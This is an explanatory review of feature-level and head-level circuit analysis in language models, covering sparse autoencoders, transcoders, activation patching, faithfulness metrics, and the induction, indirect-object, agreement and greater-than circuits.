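# What feature-level circuit analysis has found inside language models

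## Heads, features and what would count as a new mechanism

Circuit analysis explains a language model's behaviour by finding the small part of the network that produces it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside trained neural networks. A language model takes a text and gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An analyst picks one narrow behaviour, such as continuing "The keys in the box" with "are" rather than "is", and tries to find which internal parts produce it and how they connect.

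The first detailed accounts, from 2021 to 2023, mostly used attention heads as their parts. Much of this work studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads. From 2024, several groups rebuilt such accounts using "features", much smaller units that a second network learns to pick out of the model's internal activity. They did this for subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification (working out which of two people received something), brackets, and the copying of patterns from earlier in a text. A rebuilt account almost always looks richer because it has more parts and the parts have English names, but that alone does not show that anyone has learned something new about the model.

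### One sentence through a transformer

The models in question are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Take "The keys in the box", and treat each word as one token. The model starts by giving each of the five positions a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, that encodes the word and its place. Every layer then adds something to each vector. The running total at a position is its residual stream. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, one layer does two things to the stream x at a position:

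x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

In the Pythia models, a family of open models built for research, the heads and the MLP both take x as input and run in parallel, but their outputs are added to x in the same way. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "box" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The usual measure of how well the model does on a task like this one is the logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

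The vector at "box" starts out with information about "box", which is singular. The word that matters, "keys", sits three positions earlier. Only an attention head can bring information across. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that what a head does splits into two separate operations. The QK circuit compares the vector at "box" with the vector at each position up to and including "box", and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. The OV circuit is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies from a position, once it attends there:

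output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i puts on position j. A head useful for agreement might put most of its weight on "keys" and copy the information that the word is plural, but not that it relates to locks. Elhage and colleagues mention seeing heads roughly like this, which copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words and so help the model conjugate verbs.

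An MLP transforms the vector at its own position and cannot read from other positions. An early MLP at "keys" could register that the word is a plural noun, and a late MLP at "box" could turn "plural subject" into higher scores for "are", "have" and "do". This is a sketch of how a model could do the job. Several later sections describe what real models do.

Because every part adds its output to a shared stream, a later head can use what an earlier head wrote, either as content to copy or as a cue for where to attend. The split between QK and OV also lets analysts record all the attention weights in one run of the model and then hold them fixed. The heads' outputs are then linear functions of what they read, so analysts can add up contributions exactly. But this analysis takes for granted that the head attended to "keys", which is often what one most wants to explain.

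### Why heads and neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to interpret a network is to take its parts, such as its heads or the single numbers in its vectors (usually called neurons), and ask what each one responds to. These parts tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each plays several unrelated roles. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) recounts findings from an image classifier in which one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

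There are two proposed explanations, and they call for different remedies. One, stressed by Solinsky and Pakhomov, is that the axes of a vector space are arbitrary. A network could store "noun", "singular" and "animal" along three separate axes or along three directions that each involve all the axes, and its behaviour would be identical as long as the operations are linear. This applies fully to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noted that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. It applies less to neurons inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes meanings somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

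The superposition hypothesis holds that no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own axis. As the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) summarises it, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. This works because only a small fraction of features are active at any one time, so they rarely interfere with one another. On this view, researchers would look for more directions than the vector has dimensions, with only a few in use on any given input.

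Attention heads also seem to do more than one job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they took the ten learned features it contributed to most and checked whether they were related. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. That estimate depends on human judgement and on the features themselves, which might be wrong.

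The features suggested that head 2 of layer 10, written 10.2 (both numbers count from zero), does two unrelated jobs. The researchers tested this without using the features. They built one set of texts in which the model has to copy an earlier digit and another in which it has to complete a web address, then ablated each head in the layer in turn. Ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both sets.

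Polysemantic components limit what we can learn from a circuit. An analyst may correctly name a head after its job on one set of prompts, but nothing guarantees that the name will hold on other text, as Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

### Features, autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns the longer list of directions from examples. It rewrites an activation x (any vector inside the model) as a sum of a few features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

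x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, the feature. The number fᵢ(x) measures how active the feature is on this input, and for most features it is zero. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error term, whatever the sum fails to reproduce. The SAE computes the activities and the reconstruction x̂ in two steps, and training adjusts its weights to make a loss small:

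f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises total activity, with λ setting the balance. Some SAEs, including those of Solinsky and Pakhomov, drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the offset is zero. One active feature can then approximate the activation (1.3, 1.5) as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), with an error term of (0.1, −0.1). The first two directions would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but that would require two active features and more total activity.

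Real dictionaries are far larger. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the vector had dimensions, and their error terms still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. They include these errors in their circuits as separate parts, but an error term has no readable meaning, so a circuit that runs mostly through errors explains little. Human raters gave randomly chosen features an average of 53 out of 100 for interpretability, against 33 for neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so the exact figures should not be given too much weight. Solinsky and Pakhomov caution that no mathematical criterion settles whether an SAE has found the units the model really uses, and that people judge this by eye.

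SAEs describe what is in a vector at one place. They do not describe how an MLP turns one set of features into another. A feature is usually a blend of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the influence of an earlier feature on a later one through an MLP changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues in the same year, dealt with this by training a transcoder. Its equations are those of the SAE with one substitution. It reads the input of an MLP and tries to predict the output:

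TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖activities‖₁

The gain is in how features connect. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it writes to the stream. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is

(activity of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

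Only the first factor, the earlier feature's activity, depends on the text. For example, if the dot product is 0.4 and the earlier feature has activity 2 on some sentence, it contributes 0.8 there. The 0.4 is the same for every sentence. With an SAE on either side of the real MLP, there is no such constant, so an analyst who finds that a "Polish surname" feature drives a later feature on one input cannot tell whether it would do so on the next. However, the transcoder only approximates the MLP, and where its predictions are off, the connections describe the transcoder rather than the MLP.

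### Circuits and interventions

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model's computation as a graph, with terms in the computation as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They note that their nodes, attention heads, are coarser than those in a 2020 definition, which used features. In that sense, feature-level work returns to the 2020 definition, which SAEs made feasible to apply.

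Testing whether a node matters requires interfering with it, and the crudest way is ablation. Zero ablation sets the node's output to zero, an arbitrary value that later parts of the model may never have received. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the node's average output over some set of texts. Mean ablation removes what varies across those texts and keeps what is constant, so the choice of texts determines what the experiment tests.

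Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved value, and measures how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. If the score for "Paris" rises, that activation carries some information about which landmark the sentence names. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language. Path patching applies the same method to a single connection between two parts of the model.

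A part of a model can matter even if changing it leaves the output the same. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, gives the rule that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else, but Heimersheim and Nanda's examples show that this doesn't always follow. If the output needs both A and B, copying a good value of A into a run where everything else is bad changes nothing, because B is still bad, although A is essential. If either A or B is enough, copying a bad value of A into a good run also changes nothing, because B is still enough. The second case occurs in practice, as some "backup" heads perform a task only when the usual head is disabled. Copying good values into a bad run therefore tests whether a part is sufficient, and copying bad values into a good run tests whether it is necessary.

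The size of the change is the indirect effect. Let m be the measure of interest, a the node's value on the original input, and a′ its value on the other input:

IE = m(original input, with the node set to a′) − m(original input)

Marks and colleagues use "The teacher" as the original input and "The teachers" as the other. Their metric, m, is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". In a made-up example, m is −1.5 on "The teacher", and a plural feature has an activity of 0.5 on that input and 3.0 on "The teachers". Setting it to 3.0 on "The teacher" raises m to 0.5, so the feature's indirect effect is 2.0.

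Doing this one node at a time is hopeless when there are hundreds of thousands of features. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the slope of m at the original value:

estimated IE = (∂m/∂a at the original value) × (a′ − a)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every node at once. If the slope at 0.5 is 0.4 in the invented case, the estimate is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, half the true effect. This can happen when a later part of the model becomes active only once the feature is strong enough, so the slope steepens between the two values. Marks and colleagues found that this method is mostly accurate but underestimates effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They used a version that takes more compute and averages the slope over ten points between the two values. If that average is 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, which is correct. They keep only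 nodes whose estimated effect is above a threshold, so an underestimated node can drop out of the circuit.

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour a finished circuit accounts for:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the logit difference were 3.0 for M, 2.5 for C and 0.5 for ∅, faithfulness would be (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues divide C's logit difference by M's without subtracting the ∅ baseline, which here would give 2.5 / 3.0, or about 0.83.

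Discrepancies can be larger than that. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier works and found that no two matched. They also showed that the same circuit's score can change a lot with seemingly minor choices, such as whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges. A head-level circuit at 85% and a feature-level circuit at 70% are therefore not comparable if they were measured in different ways, and a higher score for the feature version would not make it the better explanation.

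### When a finer account is a new account

A feature-level account adds a mechanism if it names a variable, a route or a division of labour that the head-level account lacked, and an experiment that does not rely on the dictionary of features confirms that addition. If the steps and parts stay the same and only their names become more specific, the account just relabels the head-level mechanism. Neither the score nor the number of parts is enough to distinguish the two cases.

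In the earlier example, "The keys in the box", a head-level account might already have established that a certain head carries the subject's number to the last word. A feature-level account in which a "plural noun" feature at "keys" passes through that head and activates a "plural verb" feature at "box" would then be a relabelling. Finding that the model also counts the nouns since the subject, and gives less weight to the carried number as the count rises, would reveal a new variable. In an intermediate case, the head-level account might have shown only that the head carries something the verb depends on, and features might then identify it as number. That would add real knowledge, though less than a new mechanism would, so grouping it with either of the other cases would be misleading.

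The first condition requires more than a different diagram, and there is now good evidence for this requirement. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran an automatic circuit finder on a simple copying task in five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The 75 resulting circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens. However, the connections specific to one frequency group worked about as well for the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The same procedure did detect the difference in small transformers trained to use two truly different rules. The study treated heads and MLPs as the circuit components and did not examine the features inside them. Still, if two graphs at the same level of detail can differ this much and compute the same thing, a difference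 between graphs at different levels is even weaker evidence of a new mechanism.

The second condition guards against errors introduced by the dictionary. If ablating a feature impairs the behaviour, the direction matters. But because the same SAE supplied both the hypothesis and the tool for testing it, the result doesn't show that the feature's English label is right or that the model treats the direction as one unit. The check on head 10.2 is a good example of a more independent test. Features suggested that the head had two jobs, and the researchers then built texts for each job and ablated the whole head. Changing one property of the prompt and patching ordinary activations works equally well.

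Deciding what the older account "lacked" remains awkward. Wang and colleagues, for example, left MLPs out of their circuit for indirect objects, although the model could not do the task once they had ablated every MLP after the first layer. If a feature-level study finds an important step in an MLP, that step counts here as an addition to the head-level account. But some of the credit belongs to examining the MLPs at all, which could have been done without features.

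## What head-level analysis had established, 2021 to 2023

Head-level analysis left more for feature-level analysis to find on some tasks than on others. By 2022, researchers had worked out which heads pass information to which when a model copies repeated text or predicts an indirect object. For subject–verb agreement, they knew which neurons mattered but could not give any head a clear role until 2024.

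### Induction heads

If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared earlier in a story, "Dursley" is a good guess after the next "Mrs". In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues explained how two-layer transformers without MLPs make this guess with a pair of heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined how far the explanation extends to other models.

Take the text "Mrs Dursley … Mrs", again with one token per word. The head in the lower layer is a previous-token head. At every position it attends one step back and copies information about the token there, so the vector at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came just before. The head in the higher layer is the induction head. At the second "Mrs", its QK circuit compares the current token with these records and finds a match at "Dursley". The head attends there, and its OV circuit copies "Dursley", which raises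 that word's logit. The score that determines the attention has roughly the form

score(i, j) ≈ tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁

Here tᵢ is the token at the current position i, and tⱼ₋₁ is the token just before an earlier position j. The matrix W combines weights from both heads. Its eigenvalues are positive, which means roughly that a token scores highly against itself. The score does not depend on the token at j, which is the one the head copies, so the rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A one-layer model cannot implement this rule, because the induction head takes the previous-token head's output as input.

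GPT-2 also seems to have a second version, in which the heads pass along a token's position rather than its identity. An earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one.

Olsson and colleagues could not identify either mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit. They scored heads this way in 34 models at many points during training. They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, between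 roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, while one-layer models developed neither the heads nor the jump.

That could be a coincidence of timing, or a third change could have caused both. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to make induction easier. A head's key is the vector at an earlier position that the QK circuit compares with the current one. In the altered models, each head could mix in the key from one position further back:

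new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for induction, and one-layer models did show the jump. In two-layer models, the jump came earlier than before.

The best evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) comes from ablation. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The same experiment is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, and it was not run on the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those, the paper has mostly correlations and some examples. One head that met the definition of an induction head also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another put about 65% of its attention on the right earlier examples in an invented classification task. These examples suggest that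 induction heads can match on meaning as well as on exact tokens, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) fills part of the gap with ablations on three models that had to learn artificial sequences from context. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Ablating an equal number of other heads had little effect.

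The mechanism does not explain why models have so many induction heads. One pair of heads is enough to implement the rule, but GPT-2 small has at least three induction heads (5.1, 5.5 and 6.9). The behavioural definition does not distinguish them, because they all pass the same test. Ablating them one at a time can also mislead, because a similar head may compensate for the one removed. Kissane and colleagues later found that two of the three differ in how long a repeated passage must be for them to act on it.

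### Indirect object identification

Induction heads play a different role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main competitor is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

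One can get the right answer by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that do something close to this by working backwards from the logits with path patching, taking the patches from sentences with three unrelated names.

The model first detects the repetition at the second "John", using two kinds of attention head. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", because previous-token heads have recorded there that "John" came just before. Induction heads usually raise the logit of the token they attend to, but in this circuit their output indicates that "John" is a repeat and where the name first occurred.

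At the final "to", where the model has to produce a name, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal from it. The signal then affects where the name mover heads, mostly in later layers, attend. The name movers normally put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". When Wang and colleagues patched the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

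Finally, the name movers copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name appeared there more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

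| Class | Heads | Position | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
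| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

Nobody had predicted the last two classes, the negative and backup heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which is how they found the backup heads. One of the backups is 10.2, the head that also copies digits and completes web addresses, so "backup name mover" describes only part of what it does.

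With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which is the 87% faithfulness often quoted for this circuit. A smaller version with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1. It therefore scores better on faithfulness, even though it lacks heads that the model demonstrably uses.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If a circuit C contains everything the model M uses, then removing any set K of its heads should have the same effect on both:

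incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. The scores were small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets with scores of up to 3.09, close to the entire original logit difference. The full model must therefore have ways of finding the right name that the circuit lacks. These high-scoring sets included heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

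The circuit did help them predict errors. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time. It did so only 0.4% of the time when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

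The least understood step is what the S-inhibition heads write. These heads barely need to attend to the first "John", yet they turn the name movers away from it. They could be passing on a token signal (avoid the name "John") or a positional signal (avoid the place where the first "John" stands). In ordinary sentences both have the same effect. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs into the original run. Replacing all the names but keeping the layout makes the token signal irrelevant and preserves the positional one. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause reverses the positional signal and preserves the token one. A simple sum fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

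logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the positional signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. The token signal t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the two names have changed places. The positional signal thus matters more than twice as much as the token signal. When the positional signal was reversed and the token signal was intact, the measured logit difference was −0.99, so the model chose "John" even though the token signal still marked it as the name to avoid.

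Further patching showed that the positional signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. The signal could not encode absolute position, since patching from sentences with longer openings left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). Wang and colleagues expected it to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but they had no complete answer and called this one of the most interesting directions for future work. Kissane and colleagues later found that it depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

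### Subject–verb agreement

Early causal work on subject-verb agreement looked mainly at neurons. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues studied five sizes of GPT-2, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet. They wrote 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures the verb directly follows its subject ("The athlete confuses"), while in others an adverb, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates them ("The mother behind the cars approves").

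For each prompt they changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, then patched values from the changed prompt into the original run, one neuron at a time. Their measure was a ratio of probabilities:

y = p(wrong verb form) / p(right verb form)

indirect effect = y(with the neuron changed) / y(original) − 1

"Right" and "wrong" refer to the original subject throughout. If changing a neuron raised y from 0.10 to 0.12, its effect would be 0.2. This measure is a relative version of the indirect effect in the previous section, so the two are not interchangeable.

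Finlayson and colleagues compared layers using the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest effects. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects grew steadily towards the top of the model. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to about zero at the end. GPT-2 and Transformer-XL both showed these two patterns, and the researchers concluded that these models have two agreement mechanisms. XLNet had a single pattern for all structures, perhaps because it is trained on words in many different orders.

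The evidence for a difference is good, but "two mechanisms" may be too strong. When the verb immediately follows the subject, the model predicts it from the vector at the subject's position, which already contains the subject's grammatical number. If even one adverb comes between them, an attention head has to copy the number to the later position. The two patterns could therefore come from one way of choosing verb forms, with an extra copying step in some sentences. Effects by layer cannot settle this, because they show where neurons matter but not what information they pass on.

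Finlayson and colleagues also found that sentence structures linguists would call similar shared more of their important neurons, most clearly in layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. The GPT-2 models favoured the right verb by a wider margin when the subject was plural. They suggest that the plural form may be the default, since English present-tense verbs take a special ending only in the third-person singular. If so, a model might need to detect singular subjects more than plural ones.

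The same experiment on the attention heads of GPT-2 small revealed little. Positive and negative effects roughly cancelled, which may mean they were noise. Zero ablation gave more consistent results and identified head 0.10 in every structure. But this head always attended to the second word of the prompt, which is the subject in most of the templates, so it is unclear whether the head finds subjects or just second words. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still described the heads that different constructions might share as largely unexplored by causal methods.

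Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, did find a head with a clear role in subject-verb agreement. Their work came after the first feature-level circuits but belongs with the older approach, because it analyzes heads and neurons without a learned dictionary. They studied Gemma 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. Patching activations between singular and plural versions showed that the subject's number reaches the last position in layer 13, mostly through head 13.7.

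In the MLP of the same layer as head 13.7, neuron 2069 contributes most to the choice of verb. Gemma's neurons can take large negative as well as positive values. When this one is positive, it promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were", and when it is negative, it promotes singular ones such as "is" and "has". The output of head 13.7 raises the neuron's value after plural subjects and lowers it after singular ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà then applied principal component analysis to the head's outputs to find the directions along which they vary most. The first direction separated singular from plural subjects.

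They tested whether the model uses this direction by adding it to the head's output, or subtracting it:

new output of 13.7 = old output ± α · d

Here d is the direction found on English sentences and α sets the strength. Adding d to Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting it from sentences with plural subjects made the model prefer singular ones. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. The Spanish circuit was much like the English one, but the MLP in layer 17 mattered more, partly through a neuron that promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. Head 22.6 in Gemma 7B and head 19.3 in Gemma 2 2B play similar roles. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects.

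The steering experiment shows that the direction is enough to change the verb at a well-chosen strength, but not that the model depends on this direction alone. Head 17.4 also contributes to the right answer. It is unclear where head 13.7 gets the subject's number, because it spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, while 17.4 attends to the subject noun. Patching showed that "that" and the verb of the relative clause already hold information about the subject by the middle layers, so 13.7 may be collecting the number from those words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not explain why 13.7 attends so broadly.

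The direction d already does much of what one would expect of a "plural subject" feature. A feature-level account in which grammatical number passes through a head to neurons that promote verb forms would therefore add little to this result, except to show that other models work the same way.

### Greater-than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found a circuit in GPT-2 small in which MLPs are central. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model mostly predicts two-digit endings above 32. Several heads attend to "32" and carry it to the last position, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. The circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance, measured as the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. How the MLPs make the comparison remained unclear. The ten most important neurons in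 layer 10 together give a rough version of it, though no single neuron there does. The vectors entering the MLPs are arranged in order of year, but this order doesn't seem to explain the comparison, because ablating the dimensions that hold it barely changed performance. The circuit also operates when the answer should be an earlier year, so the model still predicts a later year when told when a war ended and asked when it started.

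None of the circuits described here covers brackets, so they provide no baseline for judging a feature-level account of how a model closes them.

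## Agreement across a relative clause, 2024

In March 2024, Marks and colleagues adapted sentences from Finlayson and colleagues to look for the features that determine the verb's form. They used Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. The 2025 version of the paper adds Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. Their circuit-based account of agreement is much more specific than the neuron study's, but they tested some parts of it far more thoroughly than others.

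### From sentence pairs to a graph

The study covers four sentence types:

| Sentence type | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

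Each prompt has a partner that differs only in the number of the subject, such as "The athletes that the managers like". The metric m is the log probability of the verb that fits the partner minus that of the verb that fits the original. For the third prompt in the table, this is

m = log p("do") − log p("does")

If a feature carries the subject's number, giving it the value it has on the partner should raise m.

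Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M. One covers the word embeddings, the vectors the model starts from, and each layer has three more, for its attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each SAE has 32,768 features, which makes more than 620,000 at every token position, of which roughly 1,900 are active on average. The attention SAEs work on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so a circuit made of their features can show that attention in a given layer delivers the subject's number, but not which head delivers it.

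A node in the circuit is one feature, or one error term, at one token position, so the same feature at "athlete" and at "like" counts as two nodes. The researchers estimated every node's indirect effect with the ten-point average of slopes described earlier, averaged the estimates over all the sentences, and for Pythia's relative-clause circuit kept the nodes whose effect was larger than 0.1 in either direction. They then estimated how much of the effect passes along each connection:

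edge effect ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u, with all nodes between u and d held fixed) × (u′ − u)

Here u is the activity of the earlier node, u′ is its value on the partner sentence, and d is the activity of the later node. Suppose a plural subject raises u from 0 to 3, each unit of u adds 0.2 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.5 to m. The edge effect is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3, well above the threshold of 0.01 for this circuit. Holding the nodes in between fixed prevents influence through a third feature from counting as a direct connection.

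On 30 of the relative-clause prompts, Marks and colleagues compared the estimated effects of nodes with the exact ones and found good agreement. They report no such comparison for edges.

### The two pathways

The word after "The athlete that the managers like" should be the singular "does", to agree with "athlete", even though the nearest noun, "managers", and its verb, "like", are both plural.

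In Pythia's circuit, features at "athlete" detect that the noun is singular. At "that", the next word, other features respond to the start of a relative clause. At "like", the last word of the clause, attention brings in the subject's number, and features in the later layers use it to favour "does" over "do".

Marks and colleagues divide this into two pathways. In the direct pathway, features that detect the subject's number promote any verb form that matches it. The boundary pathway starts from the same features but moves the number to the end of the clause with the help of features that mark where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins or ends. The direct pathway still depends on attention, because the model picks the verb at "like" and only attention can carry information there from "athlete". It differs from the boundary pathway in that it uses no boundary features.

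The graph does not show what the boundary features contribute. They could affect where a head attends, as part of a QK circuit. Or the model could store the subject's number at "that", and the OV circuit of a head at "like" could copy it from there. An edge's weight is a slope through the whole attention layer, so it does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

Every estimate of the indirect effect contains the factor a′ − a, the difference between the feature's activity on the two sentences, so a feature can enter the circuit only if its activity differs between them. A feature that simply marked the start of a relative clause would be equally active after "athlete" and "athletes", and its estimated effect would be zero however much the model relied on it. If its activity were instead 2.0 after the singular noun and 2.4 after the plural one, and the average slope were 0.5, the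 estimate would be 0.2 and the feature would enter the circuit.

The boundary features in the circuit must therefore also respond, at least slightly, to the subject's number. The method included them because of that response, which a label such as "relative clause detector" omits. The response makes them more likely to carry the number than to only steer attention. For the same reason, the method would miss a purely structural feature that controlled where an attention head attends.

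### What a faithfulness of 0.21 covers

The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated for Pythia has 86 nodes, including error terms, and a faithfulness of 0.21. Someone had to look at each feature and name it, so they tuned the threshold to give a small circuit that still had a faithfulness above 0.2.

So about four-fifths of the model's performance depends on nodes outside the circuit. These nodes might be weaker features that do the same jobs as the ones in the diagram, or they might be part of a mechanism that nobody has described. The score is compatible with both explanations.

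The evaluation also leaves out the beginning of the circuit. Early features mostly respond to particular words, and the held-out test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. Marks and colleagues therefore ignored the first third of the circuit and, in Pythia, measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards. The early steps by which the model recognises "athlete" as singular were not tested, so the 0.21 figure is no evidence for them.

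Larger circuits recover more of a model's performance. Averaged over the four sentence types, about 100 nodes account for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. When the researchers used neurons instead, they needed around 1,500 for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma to account for half. Agreement across a relative clause presumably needs more nodes than the simpler sentence types do, since 86 nodes explain only a fifth of the behaviour here, while 100 explain most of it on average.

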